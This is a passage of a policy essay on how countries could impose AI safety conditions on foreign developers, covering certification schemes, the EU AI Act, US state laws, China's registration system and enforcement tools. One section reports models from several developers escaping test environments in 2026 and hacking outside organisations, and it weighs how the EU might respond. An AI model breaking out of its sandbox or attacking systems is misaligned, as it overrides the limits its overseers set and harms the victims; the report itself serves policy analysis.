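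In 2023 the two numbers, 1,000 chips and 10²⁴ FLOP, were fairly consistent. Nvidia's H100, then the leading AI chip, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 1,000 of them need about a month to reach 10²⁴. They would need about eight years to reach the later standard threshold of 10²⁶. Leading developers now train on clusters of 100,000 chips or more. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is far too low to define the frontier today, and a regulator that used it would have to license many ordinary models.

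The low threshold would still have covered some important models. DeepSeek's V3, the base model behind the app that Italy banned in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train by the usual method of estimation, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed it. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the number as algorithms improved. Regulators would have reason to lower it because more efficient algorithms let developers do more with each operation, but as training runs grow, they would also have reason to raise it so that they can concentrate on the most capable models.

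Regulators would also have to check that a developer trained its model on the hardware it had declared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals of this kind depend on tools that are not yet good enough, such as chips that meter their own use and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model.

### What the certifier can't see

The main reason to certify countries instead of companies is to protect secrets. Some safety tests require access to a model's internal workings and training methods. If an international body tested the leading American and Chinese models itself, its staff would learn information that rival governments want. Trager and colleagues mention the belief that states used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to obtain technological secrets. In their scheme, the IAIO assesses national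 regulators, and only those regulators inspect companies.

Some secrets could still leak, because writing good standards also takes inside knowledge. If a company discovers an algorithm that makes training ten times more efficient, the compute threshold should fall, but explaining why would reveal the discovery. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA's precautions for secret intelligence, such as private briefings for a few trusted officials. The IAIO could also adopt a standard on a government's recommendation without hearing the reasons, though other governments would probably find it less convincing.

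The same secrecy makes it easier for a government to protect its own companies. The IAIO would depend heavily on what a national regulator told it, and a regulator may be lenient with a company that its government regards as a national champion. EU privacy law similarly relies on national regulators, so Ireland's backlog of cases has affected people across the EU.

When other countries accepted Boeing's 737 MAX, they relied largely on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had delegated part of the certification work to Boeing. One of the planes crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, and many other countries followed before the FAA did. They could act because they had kept the power to ban an individual aircraft model, regardless of their overall judgment of American regulation. An AI scheme would need a similar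 power to ban individual systems.

Country certification can also punish companies that did nothing wrong. Suppose a country has 20 developers, each with a 2% chance of a serious violation in a given year. If any violation led the country to lose its certificate, this would happen about one year in three, and the innocent developers would lose their foreign markets along with the guilty one. The IAIO would presumably check instead whether the regulator had dealt with the violation properly. That is fairer, but the guilty developer's products would stay on sale in the meantime.

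Another problem is that withdrawing the American certificate would cut every participating country off from every American model. Few governments would want to do that just because one company had skipped a test, so American developers might not take the threat very seriously.

### Air safety ratings

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards, audits how well each state oversees aviation, and publishes the results. National authorities then decide how to respond. When a foreign airline applies to fly to the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes its own assessment of whether the home country's aviation authority can certify and supervise the airline, normally after visiting that country. Countries whose authorities meet ICAO's standards get a Category 1 rating, and the others get Category 2.

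The FAA downgraded Malaysia to Category 2 in 2019 and Mexico in 2021. The rating means that a country's aviation authority is deficient in at least one area, such as technical expertise, trained staff, record-keeping or inspections (FAA, 2019). According to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment*, Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but not add new ones, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican-operated flights under their own names. These restrictions applied to every Mexican airline because the FAA rates the authority rather than individual carriers.

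The penalty is much milder than the IAIO's import ban, which may be why the FAA was willing to impose it on a neighbour and major trading partner. An AI version might let existing products stay on sale while blocking new models. Developers replace their models often, so even this block would start to hurt them within months.

Trager and colleagues cite civil aviation as evidence that such regimes succeed. They report that accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year they give for ICAO's founding, to 23 in 2019. In one way these figures understate the improvement, because they don't account for growth in passenger numbers. Trager and colleagues say that growth was much more than a thousandfold, and even a thousandfold increase would mean that accidents per passenger fell by over 99.9%.

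But we can learn very little about country ratings from these figures. *FAA Modifies International Aviation Safety Assessment Program*, by the American law firm Cozen O'Connor, dates the FAA's ratings to 1992, so they can't have contributed to the first 48 years of the decline. The baseline year, 1944, was also during a world war. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* treats new technology as a key reason for the long fall in accident rates. As a manufacturer, Airbus has an interest in that explanation, but few people would dispute that modern jets are safer than the aircraft of 1944.

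The counts also depend on the definition of an accident. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit whose accident database Trager and colleagues used, reported 20 fatal accidents in 2019. Its *2025 Safety Report* (2026), which covers aircraft that can carry more than 14 passengers, gives an average of 110.2 airliner accidents a year from 2020 to 2024, of which 11.8 were fatal. The figure of 23 for 2019 is therefore probably close to a count of fatal accidents only.

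Accident rates over a shorter period are more useful. In 2019 there were 20 fatal accidents, or about one per 2 million flights, a rate about 41% lower than ten years earlier. The FAA was rating countries throughout that decade, but airlines were also buying better aircraft. To isolate the effect of the ratings, researchers would have to compare countries that the FAA downgraded with similar countries that it didn't.

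### Port inspections

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits states much as ICAO does, and port authorities do most of the enforcing. Their inspectors can board a foreign ship, record its deficiencies and detain it. They choose which ships to inspect partly by flag, meaning the ship's country of registration.

The evidence is better for shipping than for aviation because researchers can follow the same ship from one inspection to the next. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, analysed 874 repeated inspections and found that reported deficiencies were 63% lower at the next inspection. Some of that fall may be a statistical effect, because inspectors pick ships that look bad, and a ship inspected at its worst tends to look better next time. The improvement is still large, but it supports inspecting individual ships, which is closer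 to testing each AI model than to certifying a country.

The evidence on judging ships by their flag country is less encouraging. *Do Port State Control inspections influence flag- and class-hopping phenomena in shipping?* uses six years of inspection data on 7,500 vessels. Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change their flag or their classification society, the private organisation that certifies a ship's condition, as were ships that had switched before. Inspectors use a ship's flag and classification society to choose their targets, so an owner can switch to avoid attention.

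AI companies could do the same. A developer whose country lost its certificate could move its legal seat to a certified country at very little cost. Trager and colleagues partly address this by suggesting that import rules depend on where the developer trained the model. The developer would then also have to train in a certified country, under that country's licensing rules, which would achieve much of the scheme's purpose.

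A flag is also only a rough guide to how safe an individual ship is. The shipping newspaper TradeWinds reports research finding that more than 70% of the vessels in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 went uninspected by port inspectors during the year of the incident. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of other ships also went uninspected. But Sabine Knapp, one of the researchers, thinks inspectors give too much weight to flags and past detentions, and estimates that better risk models could nearly halve the number of risky ships that inspectors miss.

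### Money-laundering lists

The closest precedent for the IAIO is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that assesses countries' anti-money-laundering laws and whether those laws work in practice. It has issued 40 recommendations and keeps two public lists. Countries on the grey list have serious weaknesses but have agreed to fix them. Those on the blacklist are not cooperating, and FATF calls on other countries to take measures against them. Grey-listing carries no official penalty, but banks may decide that doing business with the country is no longer worthwhile.

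Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. These figures, from FATF (2022), cover only laws and regulations. The same report shows much worse results in practice. Of the 120 countries assessed, 97% had low or moderate ratings for how well banks, lawyers and other private businesses prevented laundering, and only 10% had effective supervision. About half had adequate laws for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9% applied them effectively. FATF itself complains of a "tick box" approach.

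The contrast may be slightly exaggerated, because FATF updated many of the legal ratings after countries made improvements, while the effectiveness ratings date from the original assessments. FATF also credits its own evaluations for the rise in compliance, but a before-and-after comparison can't establish that they caused it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that FATF's effect on money laundering is hard to measure.

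Independent studies of the lists have mostly looked at flows of money, and their results vary widely. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) finds that international banks moved resources away from listed countries, and that the pressure led significantly more states to criminalise terrorist financing. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) covers 89 mostly emerging and developing countries and estimates that grey-listing cut capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. It also lists earlier studies that found small effects or none. One, using records from the international payment network SWIFT, found that listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments but sent about as many as before.

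In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case Ruchala and Nance (2021) question whether markets enforce FATF's standards at all. Banks can consult many other lists and buy detailed information about individual customers, so a general warning about a whole country may not add much.

The most recent estimate, from Lagarda and Verastegui's *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (2026), lies in between. They find that grey-listing reduces inflows by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, roughly a sixth to a third of Kida and Paetzold's figure. They set out to measure only the effect of the formal listing, not the effect of what investors had already learned during the evaluation, so a smaller estimate makes sense. The losses fall mainly on developing and emerging economies and on countries that trade heavily. After a country leaves the list, only 40–70% of the lost inflows return.

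Overall, the evidence suggests that listing does some financial harm, though probably less than commonly thought. Fear of that harm may be enough to get laws passed. U4 Helpdesk's *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2023), a review focused on sub-Saharan Africa, likewise credits grey-listing with successful reforms but also notes economic and reputational harm. Lagarda and Verastegui caution, however, that their results don't show that money laundering fell.

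For AI, this is a warning about the proposal's third step, which assesses whether a regulator can enforce its laws. An assessor can read a safety law in an afternoon, but will find it much harder to tell whether the regulator would notice that a developer had hidden a bad test result. A government under pressure to keep its certificate will naturally start with the written law, because that is easy to show.

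### Recognising company certificates

Countries can avoid judging one another's governments by recognising company certificates. An approved body in the developer's home country tests the model, and other countries accept the result without repeating the test. Someone must also check the approved bodies. In forestry, more than 40 organisations certify wood to the Forest Stewardship Council's standards, and a single accreditation body oversees them all. For electrical goods, testing bodies review one another's work, and participating countries promise not to duplicate tests.

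Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, see a basis for this in two networks that help countries accept each other's certificates, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). Both networks would have to expand to cover AI, and countries would first need to agree on what requirements a model has to meet.

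This approach is fairer to a careful developer in a badly regulated country, because the developer can earn a certificate without waiting for its government to improve. But it gives up the main advantage of certifying countries. The developer can have one version certified for export and sell a less safe version at home, and a developer that never exports doesn't need a certificate. The testers would also need the access to models that Trager and colleagues wanted to keep with national regulators. Mutual recognition mainly makes trade between strict countries cheaper and does much less to change lenient ones.

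### Licensing private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a different division of labour. They think that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, but that industry standards bodies shouldn't make what are really political choices. Their answer is an independent industry of private regulators:

1. A government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a low rate of accidents in self-driving cars.
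2. It licenses private regulators that can show they achieve that outcome, and audits them afterwards.
3. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, which can set rules, monitor compliance and penalise violations.
4. The regulators compete, which should push them to invent cheaper and better methods, including AI tools that check other AI.

A private regulator could work in many countries if each one licensed it. Two governments with different goals could license the same regulator, which would adapt its service to each. They could also recognise tests that a private regulator had carried out in each other's territory. This arrangement is more flexible than the IAIO because governments wouldn't have to agree on a common standard, and a country with few AI experts could license a regulator that already works elsewhere.

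Companies may choose the regulator with the weakest requirements. Hadfield and Clark rely on government audits and rules for competition to prevent this, but shipping suggests that may be hard. Shipowners choose and pay private classification societies, which many governments authorise to inspect ships on their behalf. The study of port inspections found that ships in worse condition were more likely to change classification society.

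Auditing is probably also harder for rare disasters than for the outcomes Hadfield and Clark use as examples. A government can count fraudulent transactions every month and take away a bad regulator's licence. If the outcome is "no model helps anyone build a biological weapon", a careless regulator and an excellent one may have identical records for years. Hadfield and Clark don't expect their model to suit every case. Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies that such regulators would oversee.

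Private regulators would do little to reduce leakage on their own, because a developer in a country that doesn't require a regulator can ignore them unless another country makes a licensed regulator's approval a condition of sale. They would be more useful for carrying out the inspections that a market-access condition needs, and an IAIO could in principle certify a country that used them.

### What governments have taken up

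Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on milestones at a global summit and settle the organisation's structure within six months. The AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023 produced a declaration of principles but no certifying body. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described international proposals for governing compute as conceptual or in early negotiation. In November 2026, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* still discussed ICAO and the IMO as possible models, but concluded that AI governance can't simply copy existing institutions.

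Governments have tried parts of this approach separately. The EU recognizes foreign privacy regimes, but this covers personal data, not the safety of models. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups for exports of advanced chips and model weights. This resembled the optional export controls in Trager and colleagues' scheme, except that the groups reflected alliances and security more than how well a country regulated AI. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

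More modest forms of cooperation are common enough that researchers rate countries on them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes criteria for whether a government has signed an AI cooperation agreement, joined investigations with other countries since 2024, or applied its market-access rules to AI services from abroad. A government could meet all of these criteria without judging whether another country's AI regulation is good enough.

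## Laws that bind developers outside the country

No international body certifies AI regulators yet, so a country with strict rules has to impose them on foreign developers directly, and few countries have tried. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared the EU with 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. Only 22% of the provisions it found were binding law, and the duties mostly fell on deployers, platforms and other firms that regulators already supervised. The EU was the only jurisdiction with a binding law that requires developers to evaluate their models.

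### A developer in Singapore

The EU's AI Act, reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), covers developers "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". A company in Singapore with no office, staff or bank account in the EU would therefore come under the Act when it places a general-purpose model it has trained on the EU market. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, "whether in return for payment or free of charge".

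A company places its model on the EU market when it opens the API to a customer in Munich, offers the weights to Europeans as a free download, or builds the model into its own chatbot and offers that to Europeans. Training the model in Singapore or selling it in Japan doesn't count.

A developer might exclude the EU in its terms, but a firm in Lyon might still build a product on the model. If the exclusion was clear, the Lyon firm takes over the developer's duties under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025. Those duties include summarising the training data, which the Lyon firm has probably never seen, so in practice it may have to use another model.

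For finished applications, which it calls AI systems, the Act also covers foreign developers and deployers "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Suppose a Berlin employer sends job applications to a recruiter in Singapore, whose software ranks the candidates. The Act applies because the employer uses the ranking in Berlin, even though nobody has sold the software in the EU. Without this clause, the employer could avoid the rules by outsourcing the task.

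Read literally, the clause also covers a consultancy in Singapore whose client happens to forward an AI-written memo to Paris. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, refers more narrowly to output intended for use in the EU, but recitals don't bind the courts. The clause doesn't cover general-purpose models. If a Singapore developer sells its model only in Asia, and a local firm uses it to do work for European clients, the firm may come under the Act while the developer does not.

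A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative there "by written mandate" before it opens its API to Europeans, according to Article 54 of the EU AI Act, which RGPD's *Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces. The representative checks that the technical documents exist, keeps copies and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the AI Office why, under a paragraph that DATUREX quotes. Most open-source developers don't need a representative.

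The company must also document the model, give information to firms that build on it, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. According to a recital, the copyright duty applies wherever the training took place, so that nobody gains an advantage by "applying lower copyright standards". Having such a policy is therefore a condition of entering the EU market, which British law did not require in the Getty case.

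The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The company must notify the Commission, test the model against attempts to misuse it, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this. Most leading Western developers have signed it, but Meta has not (Euronews, 2026).

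Schwab and colleagues cite two views on whether such duties will change models outside Europe. One is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere while giving full documentation to Europeans and very little to everyone else. Iradukunda (2025) replies that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so separate versions would cost too much. The first view seems right about documentation and the second about testing, which a developer has to do only once.

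### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Until then it depended on developers' goodwill. The Next Web reports that the EU asked Anthropic for access to its Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. The Office now has four main powers over general-purpose models:

1. It can demand documents and information (Article 91).
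2. It can evaluate a model itself, through an API or with access to the source code, if the documents are inadequate or it suspects a systemic risk (Article 92).
3. It can require the developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (Article 93).
4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

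A developer with a turnover of €200 million could therefore face a fine of up to €15 million, because 3% of its turnover would be only €6 million. One with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". This matters for a foreign developer because most of the evidence is on its servers.

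The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. It left the Act's territorial reach, its research exemption and the four powers over models unchanged. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. There is therefore little to enforce yet under the output clause beyond the bans and transparency rules.

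The Omnibus also strengthened some access conditions. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may place an AI system on the EU market if it is designed to make realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards. A foreign developer can comply by filtering requests from Europe, so the ban may not change what the developer offers elsewhere.

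The AI Office gained sole authority over applications whose developer also made the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. It can inspect these companies remotely, but it can enter only premises "located in the Union". OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in Dublin, while the Singapore company has no premises in the Union. The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion. Because these powers cover applications, the Office can inspect a developer's Dublin office more easily over its chatbot than over the underlying model.

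If one of these applications is high-risk and needs an outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for having it tested before it goes on sale, and the developer pays. This is the closest thing in the Act to a customs check. It will apply to few products, because most high-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses need to be assessed only by their own developer.

### Agents that left the test environment

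The first enforcement dispute is mostly about incidents during testing, not sales. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

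The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. The questions were routine and covered security, outside testing and monitoring. Mätzler says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions. Mätzler's firm acts as an EU representative for developers, so it benefits when developers take these duties seriously.

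OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the hacks. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews story cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), but the Commission would confirm only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

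Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such tests. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model, included in Springlex's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*, also leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", so it is unclear how the AI Office's powers apply to an unreleased model.

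The Commission told Soares that the duties for advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. The law provides some support for this. A developer must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass the compute threshold, which can happen before training ends. One recital calls for developers to evaluate models before release, and another says that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. But the recitals can't override the exemption in Article 2.

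The exemption covers testing "prior to" release, so a company can't rely on it when testing a model it already sells in the EU. If a company releases a model after testing it, the Commission can ask whether the company's risk assessment dealt with the escape. The companies' argument is strongest for a model that they never release, or that they replace with a different one.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of an AI system outside the laboratory. An agent that escapes by accident and hacks a real company does not fit this definition well, even though it has acted in the real world. Other laws, including those on computer crime, apply either way.

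The Act's text seems to favour the companies when a model is unreleased, which leaves a large gap in its protection. Suppose two developers run the same careless test and both models break out. The first developer sells its model in Europe six months later and has to explain what happened. The second keeps its model for its own researchers, so the AI Office has no sale to forbid, even if the victims are European. The Office could still threaten the developer's other products, but only if it found a breach connected with them.

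Withdrawing a model also does little good after an accident in testing. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can say it has shut one model down and moved to another. Pandit suggested holding companies to the code of practice, under which OpenAI and Anthropic promised to reassess risks after serious incidents. A missing report is much easier to prove than an inadequate risk assessment, and Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged OpenAI's failure to file a required report about a similar incident in May.

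The AI Office may also lack the staff to use its powers fully. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the office's 140 employees work on AI safety. The office has other ways to learn about conduct abroad, including a whistleblower tool described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An engineer in California, for example, can use the tool to report a hidden test result that inspectors in Brussels would not have known to request.

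### American laws triggered by training

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to regulating development itself. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not they sell it. Developers with annual revenue over $500 million must publish a safety framework that covers risks from using models inside the company, and must regularly send the state summaries of those risks.

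New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, closely follows California's law. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that registration for large developers had opened. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day as New York's law and is similar, but will also require annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require them.

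| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for the strictest duties | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue threshold | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Link to the territory | Model on the EU market | Not stated | Model developed, deployed or operating in the state |
| Deadline for most incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
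| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

None of these laws exempts foreign developers, and Illinois's presumably doesn't either. New York's covers a model that operates in the state even if its developer is in Shanghai. California's has no explicit territorial test, but the state's attorney general would have to convince a court that the court has jurisdiction over the company. Jurisdiction is easy to show if the company sells to Californians, but doubtful if it has no dealings with the state.

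The thresholds exclude most foreign developers. Schwab and colleagues note that outside estimates put Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada below California's compute threshold. A large Chinese company such as Alibaba easily passes the revenue test, but the main duties apply only if it has also trained a model above the compute threshold. The revenue test spares small firms but is a poor measure of danger, because a start-up with $100 million in revenue avoids the main duties however powerful its model is.

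These laws are also weaker as market-access conditions than the AI Act. California's SB 53 lets the attorney general seek penalties but does not let the state take a model off the market. A $1 million fine matters little to a company with $500 million in revenue, though publicity and the threat of lawsuits may matter more. SB 53 also counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, so the summer's hacks would not have been reportable unless they qualified in another way.

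The EU's powers are strong but depend on a sale. California's weak powers don't, so a developer that kept a frontier model for its own use could have to give California a risk summary but have no obligations to the EU.

### China's registration system

China has controlled access to its market for longer than either. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Like the AI Act, they exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, and regulators have applied this to chatbots in general. Early on, this could take about six months, as it did for Baidu. By the end of March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 346 services.

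The assessment includes a test of the model's answers. Under technical requirements from 2024, the developer had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. The model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of these and refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. The listed risks included discrimination and privacy as well as political content.

Under Article 20 of the 2023 rules, if a service from abroad breaks Chinese law, the Cyberspace Administration tells other agencies to take technical measures against it, which normally means blocking it. China therefore doesn't need to fine the developer or find its assets. Few other governments could copy this, because it depends on the control China already has over how its internet connects to the rest of the world.

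The 2024 requirements also kept foreign models from entering China through local firms. A company that built its service on someone else's model had to use a registered one, which in practice meant a Chinese one. To comply, Apple turned to a Chinese partner. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, confirmed in February 2025 that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold there.

The Chinese system is hard to judge as a safety measure from outside China because it mixes political control with ordinary consumer protection. It is effective as a condition of market access, but it leaves Chinese users without lawful access to some of the best models. A country can accept that loss more easily when it has strong developers of its own.

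### Conditions on government purchases

A government can also limit its conditions to what it buys. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees in the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users. It recommends barring such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warns that removing them later would take years.

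A purchasing rule doesn't require power over the developer, because the duty falls on an American contractor, which has American assets and wants to keep its contract. The rule can therefore cover even a model that the contractor downloaded for free, while an ordinary condition on sales barely applies to such a model.

How far a procurement rule affects contractors' other business depends on how it is worded. A 2018 American law on telecoms equipment barred federal agencies from buying Huawei products and from contracting, even for unrelated work, with companies that used such equipment as an important part of their systems. An AI rule that covered only what agencies buy would let a contractor use a Chinese model for its private customers, while a rule like the Huawei one would make it choose between the model and government business. Many contractors would not find it worthwhile to maintain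 two sets of software, so even the narrower rule could have some effect on what they use for private customers.

Compliance is hard to check. A software supplier can adapt a Chinese model, rename it and sell it as part of a product, and the contractor may never learn what the product is based on. The government would have to rely on suppliers' declarations and on penalties for false ones.

The chairs' proposal also depends on where a model comes from instead of how safe it is, so a well-guarded Chinese model would fail even if a poorly guarded American one passed. Origin may be a reasonable test if the worry is espionage or hidden sabotage. For other risks, a government would do better to require the same tests of every model it buys. Unlike a ban based on nationality, this would give developers abroad a reason to make their models safer.

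### Making the rule bite without local assets

When a developer has offices in a country and revenue from customers there, that country's regulator can collect a fine like any other debt. If the developer has neither there, the regulator would need help from a court in the developer's own country, which it may not get. American courts, for instance, generally don't enforce foreign fines.

Privacy regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet, €20 million in 2022. The Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024, observing that Clearview had no establishment in Europe and did not seem to be changing its conduct. Clearview called the Dutch decision unenforceable. The regulator then said it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible.

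A representative solves only part of this problem. It gives the AI Office an address and a contact who must answer its letters. But Article 101 provides for fines on the developer and doesn't mention the representative, which may be a small law firm with no control over the model. The developer also pays the representative, much as shipowners pay the private societies that inspect their ships. The duty to resign is more useful, because a developer that loses its representative can't lawfully launch another model until it appoints a new representative.

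Regulators can get further by going to the companies between a developer and its customers, such as app stores. DeepSeek told Italy's privacy regulator that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The app soon disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to both companies as illegal content. South Korea had more success. DeepSeek appointed a local representative there, suspended new downloads in February 2025 and restored the app in April after changing its privacy practices.

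The Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office a similar tool for the applications it supervises by granting it the powers of an ordinary EU product-safety authority. If a product poses a serious risk and nothing else works, such an authority can require internet companies to restrict access to the website that offers it. Article 93, by contrast, applies only to the developer. So the Office may find it easier to have a foreign chatbot blocked than to stop a foreign company from selling the underlying model through an API.

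A country can also restrict foreign developers by requiring payment companies to block payments to them. In 2006 the United States made it illegal for gambling sites to accept payments for unlawful bets and told banks to block those payments. PartyGaming, a Gibraltar company that earned most of its revenue from Americans, stopped taking their bets almost at once. Smaller sites kept operating and found other ways to be paid, and smaller AI developers would probably do the same. The method works best on companies large enough to need ordinary banks.

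If a developer rents servers from an American or European cloud company with data centres in the EU, that company is unlikely to defy a lawful order to stop hosting the developer's model for European customers. A developer that runs its own servers in Asia avoids that pressure, though it still needs some way to reach and charge its users.

Governments can also act against customers. In 2021 Sweden's privacy regulator fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, for using Clearview, without having to act against Clearview itself. Businesses and public bodies are fairly easy to deter with fines because they have lawyers and reputations. Individuals are harder to deter, and few governments would want to fine people for using a chatbot.

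Suppose a foreign developer with no European assets earns €50 million a year from EU customers, and complying with the law would cost it €10 million a year. A €15 million fine that nobody can collect gives it no reason to comply. If app stores, payment companies and business customers cut its European revenue by 80%, it loses €40 million a year and should comply. If they can cut only 10%, it loses €5 million and will probably not comply. A developer that earns nothing in Europe because it gives its model away has no revenue there to lose.

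## How hosted models, downloadable weights and embedded AI get past the border

A condition on sales is useful only if someone can tell that a model has reached a user in the country. The developer of a hosted model can usually tell, though sometimes not precisely enough. Once people have copied a set of weights a few times, often nobody can tell. If engineers abroad used a model to design a product, the product may contain no trace of it.

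### What a developer knows about its users

The developer of a hosted model sees the IP address behind each request, the card or account used to pay for it and, for business customers, a company name and address. A regulator can demand the developer's records and hold the developer responsible, along with any cloud company that resells the model.

To follow a country's rules only in that country, the developer sorts its users by signals such as IP address and payment card. An IP address usually shows the user's country, although people can route their traffic through another one. A payment card shows where the bank is. Neither shows who controls the account. Anthropic doesn't allow customers in China, but *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) acknowledges that companies from restricted regions kept access through subsidiaries in other countries. A location check will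 approve these subsidiaries because they really are in those countries. Anthropic therefore added an ownership rule covering companies more than half owned by firms from an unsupported region.

Determined organisations can get around such rules too. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make over 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Anthropic competes with all three, and the accusation rests on its own analysis. The case also shows an advantage of hosting, because Anthropic had the records to trace the accounts afterwards and caught one of the campaigns while it was still running.

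A developer can also ask users for identity documents. The Free Press Journal (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic began to require a government photo ID and a live selfie from users in what the company called "a few use cases". Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that an outside firm, Persona, holds the images, and lists driving licences among the accepted documents. An American driving licence identifies someone but generally doesn't show whether they are a citizen, which the American government wanted to know two months later.

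### The June 2026 order

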